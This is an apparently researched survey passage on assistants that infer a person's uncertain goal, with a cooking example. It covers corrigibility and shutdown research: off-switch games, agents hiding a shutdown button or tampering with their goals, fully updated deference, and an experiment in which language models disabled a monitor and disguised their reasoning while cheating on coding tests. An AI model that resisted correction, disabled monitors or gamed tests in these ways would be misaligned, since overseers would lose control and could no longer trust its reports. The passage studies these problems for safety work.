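Planning with the averaged reward function means assuming that the helper will never learn anything more. Planning with the short-cut means assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so an action gets no credit for being informative. Suppose the cook has left the room and a recipe card lies on the counter. Reading it loses 1 point but reveals the goal, while standing still loses 0.1 and reveals nothing. Under the short-cut, the helper is expected to know the goal on the next step anyway, so standing still scores 9.9 and reading the card scores 9. The helper therefore stands still,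 learns nothing and makes the same choice again, whereas a full planner would read the card.

Fern and colleagues defend the short-cut because people's actions often reveal their goals quickly, even if the assistant doesn't try to find out. They tested it in a game in which a person crosses a grid of 49 cells to collect an item, opening a door at each step unless the assistant has already opened the right one. With 12 graduate students as players, two versions of the short-cut reduced the number of actions by 55% and 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In simulations, the short-cut alone saved 54% and took 0.03 seconds per decision. Looking three steps ahead with a small sample of possible responses raised the saving to 62% but took 2.6 seconds. Opening the wrong door carried no penalty, so the game hardly tested the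 caution that a 20-point mistake calls for.

Solving a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even though hiding only the goal might seem to make it easier than other POMDPs. Fern and colleagues prove this by turning a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The person and the assistant take turns setting the variables of a formula with many clauses, and the person's secret goal is to make one particular clause true. The person sets variables at random, which gives the assistant no clue about the clause until the end. The assistant can be sure of success only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true whatever the person does, and deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological", since real people's actions usually give some evidence of what they want.

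They also identify a class of problems, helper-action MDPs, in which a simple rule guarantees a limit on rejected offers. In these problems, the assistant offers help with one action at a time, the person accepts whenever the action suits their goal, and a rejected offer does no harm. The rule is to offer the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their prior probabilities. Each rejection then at least halves the total prior probability of the remaining goals. With 30 equally likely recipes, the person can reject at most four offers before only one recipe is left. Finding the best possible policy is still PSPACE-complete in this class. The guarantee doesn't apply if wrong help can ruin dinner or if the cook changes recipe.

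### Putting rewards on one scale

Averaging reward functions only makes sense if a point means the same under each of them. Suppose the designer of the first example had used smaller units for R_B, making all its values ten times larger. A helper that knew the goal was B would behave as before. But an uncertain helper would now score helping with B at 28 and preparing at 13.8, so it would help with the less probable goal. Adding a constant to every value of R_B would make no difference, because it would change every option's score by the same amount.

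*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that assigns equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Baking the cake has an expected utility of 0.5 and causing the deaths has an expected utility of 1.5, so the agent causes the deaths. This result depends on treating one death under the second function as worth the same as one cake under the first, and neither function justifies that exchange rate.

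Watching the person does not determine the scale of the rewards either, because the Boltzmann model can only recover β multiplied by the reward, so the designer has to choose a scale. One method is to rescale each reward function so that the best achievable outcome scores 1 and the worst scores 0, but this makes boiling an egg as important as finishing a wedding cake. Another is to measure every goal in a shared unit, such as the minutes of work the helper saves, which is easier to defend when the person's goals differ mainly in the steps they require. Following only the most probable goal avoids having to choose a scale, which is the main argument for that rule.

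### Rewards that arrive after a switch

Some help doesn't benefit the cook until much later. If the cook may have changed goals by then, the helper should weight the reward by its prediction of the cook's goal at that time rather than by its current belief. It gets this prediction by repeating the switching filter's prediction step once for each step of the delay.

In the two-goal example, with a belief of 0.98 in A and a switch probability of 0.05, helping with A is worth 9.4 points if the reward comes immediately. If the reward depends on what the cook wants ten steps from now, the predicted belief in A is only 0.67 and the same help is worth almost nothing. Once the delay exceeds five steps, neutral preparation is the better choice. A helper that expects switches will therefore confidently hand over a chopped onion for tonight's recipe but hesitate to start a marinade, which is useful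 only later.

A planner over beliefs can handle this by letting the hidden goal change between steps. It also accounts for the helper's ability to watch the cook in the meantime and abandon the marinade if necessary.

### Overwriting a goal or learning it

All these methods reweight the candidate reward functions without overwriting any of them. A designer could instead build a helper that maximises R_salad until the cook presses a button, which replaces R_salad with R_stew. A helper that can foresee this has a reason to hide the button, because an evening spent on stew scores badly under R_salad. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the same incentive for an agent that cares only about its current goal and does better on that goal if nobody presses its shutdown button.

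Skalse and Shovelain also reject having the agent judge plans by the reward function it will have afterwards, because such an agent would gain by tampering with its own goals. A kitchen helper, for example, would benefit from getting itself assigned to an easy task such as making toast.

Skalse and Shovelain suggest giving the agent one fixed aim, which the designer specifies indirectly by describing a process that would produce a sequence of improving utility functions. The agent's aim is to maximise the function that this sequence converges to. In their example, simulated people spend years working out what humans want, then pass their best guess and their notes to the next group. The agent never has to run the process, and can treat the limit as an unknown fact to learn about by any means available. Such an agent would welcome information about its aim and resist only attempts to replace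 that aim. But the designer has to find a process that converges to the right function. If the process can gather new information, for example through a survey, the agent may be able to influence the result.

A helper that infers the cook's goal applies the same idea on a smaller scale. If the cook announces a switch to stew, this helper gains information it can use to score higher, while a helper running on R_salad loses its objective.

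### Dewey's value learner

Dewey's value learner, which weighs utility functions by their probability, is the general form of this design. In Armstrong's notation, it chooses the action a that maximises

$$\sum_w P(w \mid e, a) \sum_u P(u \mid w)\, u(w)$$

where e is the evidence so far, w is a complete possible future, and P(u | w) is the probability that u is the correct utility function given everything that happens in that future.

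It matters that this last probability depends on w. Suppose that before it acts, Armstrong's agent can ask which is good, cake or death, and that it will believe the answer. The table shows the expected utility of asking and of not asking.

| How the agent calculates | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| With its present belief | 1 | 1.5 |
| With the belief it will hold in each future | 2 | 1.5 |
| As above, but it can predict that the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

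In the first row, the agent uses its present belief, which gives cake only half weight, to judge the cake it would bake after hearing "cake". Learning looks like a waste, so the agent avoids it. Dewey's rule corrects this mistake, as the second row shows. The third row shows a different problem, which Armstrong calls motivated value selection. The agent knows what it would hear, but as long as it doesn't ask, it can keep giving death half weight and get 1.5.

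Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each utility function later must equal the probability it gives that function now. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must therefore already believe that cake is the right goal, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. The condition must also hold given any further fact. Otherwise the agent could keep its overall probability for cake at one half and still avoid someone who was going to say "whichever is harder to make is the good one".

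A Bayesian helper satisfies this condition if the cook's goal exists independently of the helper's questions and the helper updates correctly on the answers. The helper can fail the condition if the designer defines the right goal as whatever the cook ends up saying, because the helper could then influence its own evidence.

Armstrong says it isn't clear how to build a general agent that satisfies the condition, so he also proposes one that is indifferent to being overwritten. When a signal replaces utility function u with v, the agent's new utility is

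$$v - E(v \mid \text{switch}) + E(u \mid \text{no switch})$$

plus a constant left over from earlier switches. The correction cancels out whatever the agent would expect to gain or lose from the change, so it has no reason to block the signal or bring it about. The drawback is that the agent plans as though no change were coming. Even if it knew that the cook would abandon the salad at eight o'clock, it would pour away the last of the stock at five to eight if that made the salad slightly quicker. Armstrong accepts this as a consequence of indifference. A helper that tracks an uncertain goal would keep the stock.

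### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about the goal can also give an agent a reason to let a person stop it. In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

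Suppose the helper proposes to help with A, and the payoffs are the same as before. The next table compares acting immediately with waiting for the cook's decision, both for a cook who never makes mistakes and for one who decides wrongly 5% of the time.

| Belief in A | Act immediately | Wait, cook always right | Wait, cook wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
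| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

At a belief of 0.6, waiting earns more than even the 3 points for neutral preparation. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the belief rises. It never drops below zero if the cook is infallible, but if the cook sometimes errs, the helper does better by going ahead without permission once its belief passes 0.974.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

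$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions closely track what is good for them. The second is large when the robot is confident and the person is likely to overrule it. Some robots should not wait for the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

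Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the simulations, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior.

### When the belief becomes sharp

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources available, a robot might disable its switch and learn what it needs before deciding. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach. An agent that learns by watching people will eventually learn all it can from them, and will then have no reason to defer to them. If it foresees this, it may avoid being shut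 down now so that it can pursue the goal later, when it knows more. Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help, because an agent with nothing left to learn can average its candidate utility functions and act on the result as if it were a single fixed goal.

The reply is that an agent has good reason to defer less once its belief has concentrated on the truth. A helper that knows the cook wants stew, and that the cook sometimes presses the wrong button, serves the cook better by ignoring the slip. Arbital grants that the problem would disappear if designers could write down a prior that reliably leads to the right values. The disagreement is over whether they can. If the true goal is outside the hypothesis space, the agent may become certain of something false and treat every protest as noise. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates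 this with an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and uncertain only about the colour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey's similar argument that a wrong prior about people's values or rationality can leave an agent resistant to correction even within the framework meant to prevent this.

Allowing for changing goals helps to some extent, because the helper never becomes completely certain of the current goal. In the two-goal tracking example, its belief levelled off at 0.92 with a switch probability of 0.2, low enough that it would still wait for permission from a cook who errs 5% of the time. With a switch probability of 0.05, the belief reached 0.98, just high enough for the helper to go ahead without permission. A moderate error in the assumed switch probability could therefore determine whether the helper defers.

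Later work has made the conditions for deference more precise. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that when people are only boundedly rational, a robot will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about their utility instead of relying on a single best estimate. They also show that people forced to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently each time, which makes them look irrational. A robot that learns from such choices will underestimate how much their decisions are worth. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that even a robot that shares the person's aims may resist shutdown if it knows something the person doesn't.

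### Accepting updates without uncertainty

Other designs make an agent accept correction without relying on uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of task success can outweigh disobeying it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also builds acceptance of shutdown into the agent's utilities and proves that a small set of these utilities is sufficient in a version of the off-switch game.

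Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from almost any goal and converts it into one that accepts updates sent through designated channels. The construction has four steps:

1. It gives the agent the option of refusing an update at no cost, as part of every action. The agent then has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways.
2. It calculates how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates.
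3. It rewards the agent with that value as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it actually refuses. The agent cares only about this immediate reward.
4. It adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting updates.

For an action a, the new reward is

$$R_C(s, a) = Q_G(s, a \text{ while refusing updates}) + \delta \cdot [\text{accepts updates}]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. Suppose a salad-making helper would earn 10 points by going straight to the lettuce and 9 by first hiding the cook's button. With δ = 0.1, going straight to the lettuce scores 10 with refusal and 10.1 with acceptance, while hiding the button scores at most 9.1. The best choice is to get on with the salad and accept a change if one comes. Hudson proves that the transformed goal costs nothing in performance as long as nobody requests an update.

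Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the prompt gave passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When it gave the transformed goal instead, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on 92% of the tasks. As Hudson intended, the transformation removed the incentive to resist correction but left the bad goal in place. The experiment only changed the prompt, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model on such a goal.

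Unlike the off-switch game, this method does not require an agent that is already trying to do what people want, but it also gives the agent no way to learn what they want. Someone has to notice a mistake and send the update, possibly after the agent has done damage, and the agent will accept a harmful update as readily as a good one. Hudson also notes that the method does not discourage the agent from blocking updates when it can do so without giving anything up. In principle, a designer could combine this method with goal inference by applying the transformation to the helper's objective of maximising expected reward. The helper would then learn the cook's goal from evidence and also accept corrections to its prior or its list of recipes.

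### Preferences that change every round

None of these designs comes with a guarantee of how well the assistant will do when the person's goal keeps changing. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove one for repeated assistance games. In each of T rounds, the person has a private preference θ, which may differ from the previous round's. The person acts, and the assistant responds and then sees the reward they share.

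They measure performance by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^t, \pi_A^t; \theta_t)$$

The person's policy π_H assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's policy π_A assigns a response to each action. Fixed policies can work even when preferences change. If the cook always takes out a stockpot when they want stew, and the helper always responds by fetching stock, the two will do well however often the cook's plans change from one evening to the next.

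The algorithms guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. In the long run, the pair's average reward will therefore be at least about 63% of what the best fixed policies would have earned. Total regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. This requires the person to change policy rarely and the assistant to adapt quickly when they do. The assistant learns separately which response to each of the person's actions earns the most, so it does not need a probability for each goal.

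The factor of 0.63 comes from the maximum coverage problem. If the cook has only k distinct signals, the helper can have at most k different responses, each of which suits some set of preferences. Choosing the k responses that together suit the most preferences is a maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) of the optimum is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to show that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

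The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round. Suppose there are three dishes, the cook can signal only with a pot or a bowl, and the pair score 1 point when the helper identifies the right dish. In hindsight, some fixed code would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds. But an opponent who picks each preference after seeing how the pair have played can limit them to half a point per round on average. The cook and the helper choose their policies independently in each round, and for at least one dish the chance that the cook's signal and the helper's reading of it match is no more than one half. If the opponent picks such a dish in each round, the pair fall further behind the best fixed code by an average of at least one sixth of a point per round, however long they play.

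This result means that the guarantee no longer applies if the helper's actions affect what the cook wants next. It does not show that assistance must fail whenever preferences respond to what has happened, because real cooks are not opponents. The model also requires the cook to follow a learning algorithm, the helper to see the reward after every round, and both to take only one action per round.

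## Acting before the goal is clear

The payoff table in the last section included a safe option, neutral preparation, which earned 3 points whatever the cook wanted. In a real kitchen, the helper has to find safe options itself. It can take steps that most of the candidate goals share, or avoid closing off any goal until it knows more. It can also make the cook freer to act, which doesn't require guessing a goal, or try to get better evidence.

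### Doing what most candidate goals need

Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, built a simulated home assistant that looks for shared steps. It watches someone do one of five kinds of chore, such as setting a table or stocking a fridge, with 661 possible goals in all. The assistant repeats this procedure:

1. A neural network compares the current state of the home with its starting state and proposes 20 goals.
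2. For each proposal, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps.
3. When the person acts, the assistant discards every proposal whose predicted plan does not include that action. If none are left, or the 15 steps are over, it draws 20 new ones.
4. It lists the subgoals that appear in the remaining plans and goals, such as "a plate is on the kitchen table", and scores each one.
5. It takes the first step towards the subgoal with the highest score.

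The score of a subgoal e is

$$V(e) = w_r\, p(e)\max(L_M(e) - L_H(e),\, 0) - w_c L_H(e) - w_m \Delta(e)$$

Here p(e) is the share of the remaining proposals that include the subgoal, L_M is the number of steps the person would need to reach it, and L_H is the number the assistant would need. The last term, Δ, penalises moving things further from where they started, which gives the assistant a reason to put back anything the person turns out not to need.

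Suppose all 20 proposals involve a plate, which goes on the kitchen table in 11 of them and on the coffee table in nine. The person would need 20 steps to get a plate and 30 to put it on either table. The assistant would need eight steps to hand one over and 12 to put it on a table. With w_r and w_c both set to 1, as in the paper, and ignoring the last term, handing over the plate scores (20 − 8) − 8 = 4. Putting it on the kitchen table scores 0.55 × (30 − 12) − 12, or about −2, so the assistant hands it over. If the person then walks to the kitchen table and rules out the coffee table, putting the plate on the kitchen table scores (30 − 12) − 12 = 6 and becomes the better choice.

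In one test, the assistant stood still until the person picked up a fork, then went to fetch a plate. It hadn't yet determined which table the person was setting or for how many people.

Over 100 test tasks, this method saved more time than the alternatives, including a planner that always helped with the most probable goal. Its advantage over that planner was larger when the neural network had trained on 300 examples instead of 6,000, so considering several goals helped more when the network's guesses were worse. In 40 more trials, ten people played the person's part, and the methods tested ranked in the same order.

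The test in step 3 eliminates the true goal after a single slip by the person, at least until the network proposes it again, whereas a Boltzmann observer would only lower the goal's probability. The score counts the goals that a subgoal serves but not those it makes impossible. If 18 proposals need beaten eggs and two need boiled ones, beating the last eggs gets nearly full credit.

### Keeping options open until the goal is known

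Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, points out that correcting a reward function can come too late. If a badly specified reward function leads a factory robot to break expensive equipment, fixing the function does not repair the equipment.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, ask how an agent should act if it will learn its goal only later. In their delayed specification assistance game, the person and the assistant both see the state, but only the person knows the reward function. The person announces the full reward function at a random time t. Until then, the assistant learns nothing about it and cannot affect when the announcement comes. A taxi driver waiting for the next booking is in roughly this position, and should wait near many likely customers.

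The value of an early policy has two parts:

- After the announcement, the assistant should follow the best policy for the goal it has heard. If that goal is g and the state is s_t, this is worth V_g(s_t).
- Before the announcement, the assistant's actions can't depend on g, so it passes through the same states whichever goal is true. Its average reward in each of those states is the expected reward, R̄(s).

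Adding these together, with discount factor γ, gives

$$E\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i) + \gamma^t \sum_g b(g)\,V_g(s_t)\Big]$$

The best early policy therefore balances expected reward now against the ability to pursue many possible goals later. The sum over g measures that ability by averaging the value of the best plan for each goal, so a state scores well if it is a good starting point for most of the likely goals, even if no single plan would serve them all.

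Suppose the helper gives stew a probability of 0.6 and risotto 0.4, and both need the last of the stock. Starting the stew earns an average of 2 points per step until the cook names the dish, while clearing the counter earns nothing. Once the cook names the dish, the helper can earn another 10 points, unless the dish is risotto and the stock is already in the stew. If the cook names the dish after t steps, then, ignoring discounting, starting the stew earns an average of 2t + 6 points in total and clearing the counter earns 10. The helper should therefore clear the counter if t is 1 and start the stew if t is 3 or more.

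If the chance of an announcement is the same at every step, p, then the time already spent waiting says nothing about how much longer the wait will be. Turner and colleagues prove that the problem then reduces to an ordinary MDP with the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\sum_g b(g)\,V_g(s)$$

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. An assistant can solve this efficiently once it has V_g for each goal, which avoids planning over beliefs.

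They used the game to evaluate attainable utility preservation, a method Turner had developed earlier. It rewards an agent for its task but penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue a set of randomly generated reward functions. They compared this agent with one rewarded only for the task, and revealed a new reward function at step 10. In a small grid world where the quickest route shoves a crate permanently into a corner, the penalised agent did better on 78% of 1,000 random reward functions. In another grid world, where the agent could bump into a person pacing back and forth, it did better on only 49%, and they were unsure why the results differed.

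An agent that values its own ability to pursue many goals could also become hard to control. Turner and colleagues warn that it may prevent people from correcting it or move out of their easy reach. The assistant in the game can't interfere because it can't affect when the announcement comes, but a real assistant could block the announcement by turning off its microphone.

### Increasing what the person can do

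An assistant can protect the person's options instead of its own. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much control the person has over what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} \big[H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s)\big]$$

A is a sequence of T actions by the person, S_T is the state they end up in, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information between actions and outcomes, or how much knowing the person's actions reduces uncertainty about where they end up. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If the outcome of every sequence is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach, so opening a second door to the same room doesn't increase it. Someone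 who can reach four different states has two bits of empowerment, and someone who is stuck has none.

Du and colleagues compared this method with goal inference in a grid world where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a corner or in the centre. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. The step counts include only successful trials.

| Assistant | Success, corner | Steps, corner | Success, centre | Steps, centre |
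|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates | 100% | 4.4 | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers goal from two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.5 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers goal, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.4 | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 5.2 | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when the list of possible goals was short and included the true one. When it failed, the assistant had usually pushed a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment at that point would have freed the square, and suggest combining the two methods.

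They also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could override their controls but couldn't see the landing site. Empowerment was too slow to calculate during play, so they rewarded the copilot for a rough substitute, the spread of positions the craft reached in ten short random simulations. This raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%, mostly because the copilot kept the craft steady. But when the researchers gave the reward too much weight, the copilot made the craft hover and prevented the person from landing, because a craft in the air can reach many more positions than one that has landed.

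*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of empowerment that scales to larger problems and counts only the futures that the person's own behaviour tends to produce. The assistant learns to predict later states with and without knowing the person's current action, and its reward is higher when knowing the action improves the prediction. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, empowerment sets a lower limit on the reward that a noisily rational person can expect. That expected reward is averaged over goals spread evenly across all possible states, so the result does not guarantee help with the person's actual goal.

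They tested the method with simulated partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The table shows average scores in three kitchen layouts.

| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and colleagues | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the reward function | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Du and colleagues | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

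The assistant that inferred a reward function did about as well as random actions in two layouts and much worse in the third, so beating it is weak evidence against goal inference in general. Puig and colleagues found the opposite ranking in household tasks, where an assistant based on empowerment saved little time. But that assistant ignored what the person had done and only picked the most common subgoal among randomly drawn goals, so it was a crude version of the methods above.

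Having more options can also make choosing harder. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that allows for people's mistakes:

$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}$$

V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they tried. With ζ = 2, two goals that the person is certain to achieve if they try give 1 bit of power, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0, so reliable options count for more. Suppose the cook chooses from a menu with Boltzmann noise and β = 2, where the right dish scores 1 and the others score 0. The cook has 0.63 bits of power with two dishes on the menu, 1.09 with six, and only 0.31 with 30.

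Heitzig and Potham trained a robot to increase this measure in a grid world where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside. Their analysis also found worrying incentives. The robot might mislead people about how others will behave if the false belief helps the misled people achieve more, and it might disable its own pause button if it estimates that it is very helpful.

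A more basic objection is that people often choose to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the parents' empowerment might hinder them. Similarly, a cook who pours the stock into a stew can no longer use it for risotto, but cares more about making dinner than about keeping that option. Empowerment is therefore more useful for deciding which obstacles an assistant should remove than for deciding how it should finish a task.

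Empowering one person can also disempower someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a bystander in grid worlds with an assistant trained to help one user. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on its objective and abilities. They compare this to a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the few available meeting rooms. Heitzig and Potham's measure limits such trade-offs when it combines several people's power. Giving more power to someone who already has at least two options can't offset taking away another person's last choice between two options.

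### Prompting a revealing action

The helper can also act to make its belief narrower. The information gain of an action is the amount by which it is expected to reduce the entropy of the belief:

$$IG(a) = H(b) - \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,H(b_o), \qquad H(b) = -\sum_g b(g)\log_2 b(g)$$

Here o is what the helper observes after taking action a, such as the cook's answer or next move, and b_o is the helper's updated belief. With 30 equally likely recipes, the entropy is 4.9 bits. Asking "Is it a Greek salad?" gains only 0.2 bits on average because the answer will probably be no. Asking "Pan or bowl?" gains a full bit if the answer splits the recipes evenly.

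The person's next action can answer the same question without anyone speaking. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes critical decision points, which are states where different goals call for different next actions. The paper scores each state by how much the goals disagree:

$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(P(\cdot \mid s, g_i),\, P(\cdot \mid s, g_j)\big)$$

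D is a distance between two probability distributions over the person's next action. A state is a critical decision point if M is above a chosen threshold. While the vegetables are on the shelf, a cook would fetch them for either a salad or a stew, so watching the cook reveals little about which dish is being made. Once everything is on the counter, the cook would put the kale in a bowl for salad or in a pan for stew. A robot can reach this point sooner by fetching the remaining ingredients and leaving the next step to the cook.

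To find such actions, the robot plans up to four moves ahead, alternating between its own moves and the cook's, and usually considers the five most likely actions at each move. It favours sequences in which its actions suit many recipes and the cook's actions would reveal the goal. It takes the first action of the best sequence, watches the cook, updates its belief and plans again.

The researchers tested this with simulated cooks and 30 recipes. A meal took an average of 18.7 steps if neither partner wasted any.

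| How the robot chose its actions | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the full history | 0.7 |
| Maximising information gain | 7.0 |
| Critical decision points, using only the current state | 9.5 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which helps with the likeliest recipe | 11.0 |

The robot that maximised information gain often took specific actions too early, such as fetching an onion when the cook was making a smoothie. When the robot considered only how many recipes an action suited, it guessed the recipe fairly well but took many unnecessary steps.

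The same idea worked in a game of hide-and-seek, where the hider had a reason to conceal the goal. The seeker robot let itself be seen so that the hider would flee towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight. The hider resumed the original route, and the seeker saw which way it went. In a test with real robots, where a researcher steered the hider, the seeker needed an average of 27 steps to catch it, compared with 66 when exploring at random and 51 when simply chasing the hider.

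The cooking test's results depend heavily on its rules. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed recipe. As in the earlier cooking test, nobody could wait or repeat an action, so the cook soon ran out of actions that didn't reveal the recipe. A real cook could take time to think, or do something unrevealing like putting the kettle on. The earlier test with changing recipes also suggested that prompting is not enough if the robot assumes a fixed goal. Prompting someone may also change what they want, and their next action would then partly reflect the robot's influence.

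### When to ask

Asking is the most direct way to get evidence, but it takes the cook's time and attention. According to the 2026 study, repeated questions are a burden and may interrupt a conversation or another task. In the earlier work on words and actions, a couple of questions per meal clearly improved the robot's first guesses, but whether they were worthwhile depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong guess would have been.

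The payoffs from the last section show how to compare the two. Helping with the right goal earns 10 points, neutral preparation earns 3, and a wrong guess loses L. If the cook always answers correctly, asking is worth 10 minus the cost of the interruption. With a belief of b in goal A, where A is the more likely goal, the helper should ask if the interruption costs less than

$$10 - \max\big(3,\; 10b - L(1-b)\big)$$

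| Belief in A | Highest cost worth paying if a mistake loses 20 | Highest cost worth paying if a mistake loses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A helper that is 90% sure should therefore accept a 2-point penalty for interrupting if a mistake would ruin dinner, but not if the cook could easily correct it. These limits assume that the helper must otherwise act immediately. If it can watch one more action without penalty, as in the earlier example where that was worth 4.5 points, the largest penalty worth accepting at a belief of 0.60 falls from 7 points to 5.5.

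Information gain doesn't measure these stakes. Learning whether the cook wants olives may provide a full bit of information, but it doesn't help if the helper would fetch the same bowl either way. Asking also reveals little if the cook hasn't decided yet.

Even a clear instruction may be worth checking. Heitzig and Potham found that a robot maximising their measure would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying, because this catches mistakes. If the action is irreversible, asking also leaves the person free to decide for longer. In a simple model where the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, the robot asks twice and then obeys, because asking forever would leave the person with no real choice.

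### Matching the response to the situation

If the helper can quickly undo a mistake, it should usually act on its best estimate and correct itself if needed. Walking towards the wrong cupboard wastes a few seconds, and asking about it could waste more. If all 661 household goals were equally likely, identifying one would take at least nine or ten yes-or-no questions. When there are many candidates, steps that most of them share are a good choice. For example, after seeing someone pick up a fork, the helper can fetch a plate and use the time to learn which table they are setting.

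The helper should be more cautious about actions it can't undo. If the cook will soon reveal the dish, the helper should keep the stock and do something else. If there are only two or three candidate dishes and the next step can't wait, asking is usually worth the interruption. When the cook is too busy to answer, the helper can fetch the remaining ingredients and watch whether the cook puts the kale in the pan or the bowl.

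Even a long list of candidate goals may leave out the true one. In that case, "Salad or stew?" is a poor question, and a step that suits every listed recipe may not suit the real one. The helper can still clear a blocked counter or unlock the pantry, since these steps help with almost any dish. It can also ask "What are you making?", which lets the cook name a dish that isn't on the list.

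## When the evidence is ambiguous or the model of the person is wrong

Even if a helper's model of the person is exactly right, the helper can remain unsure of the person's goal, because two goals can call for the same action. A wrong model is a more serious problem, because Bayes' rule will still produce a belief that looks normal.

### A limit on what one action can reveal

Lazarski and Fisac give an example in which a person and a robot build a four-block shape together. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the last.

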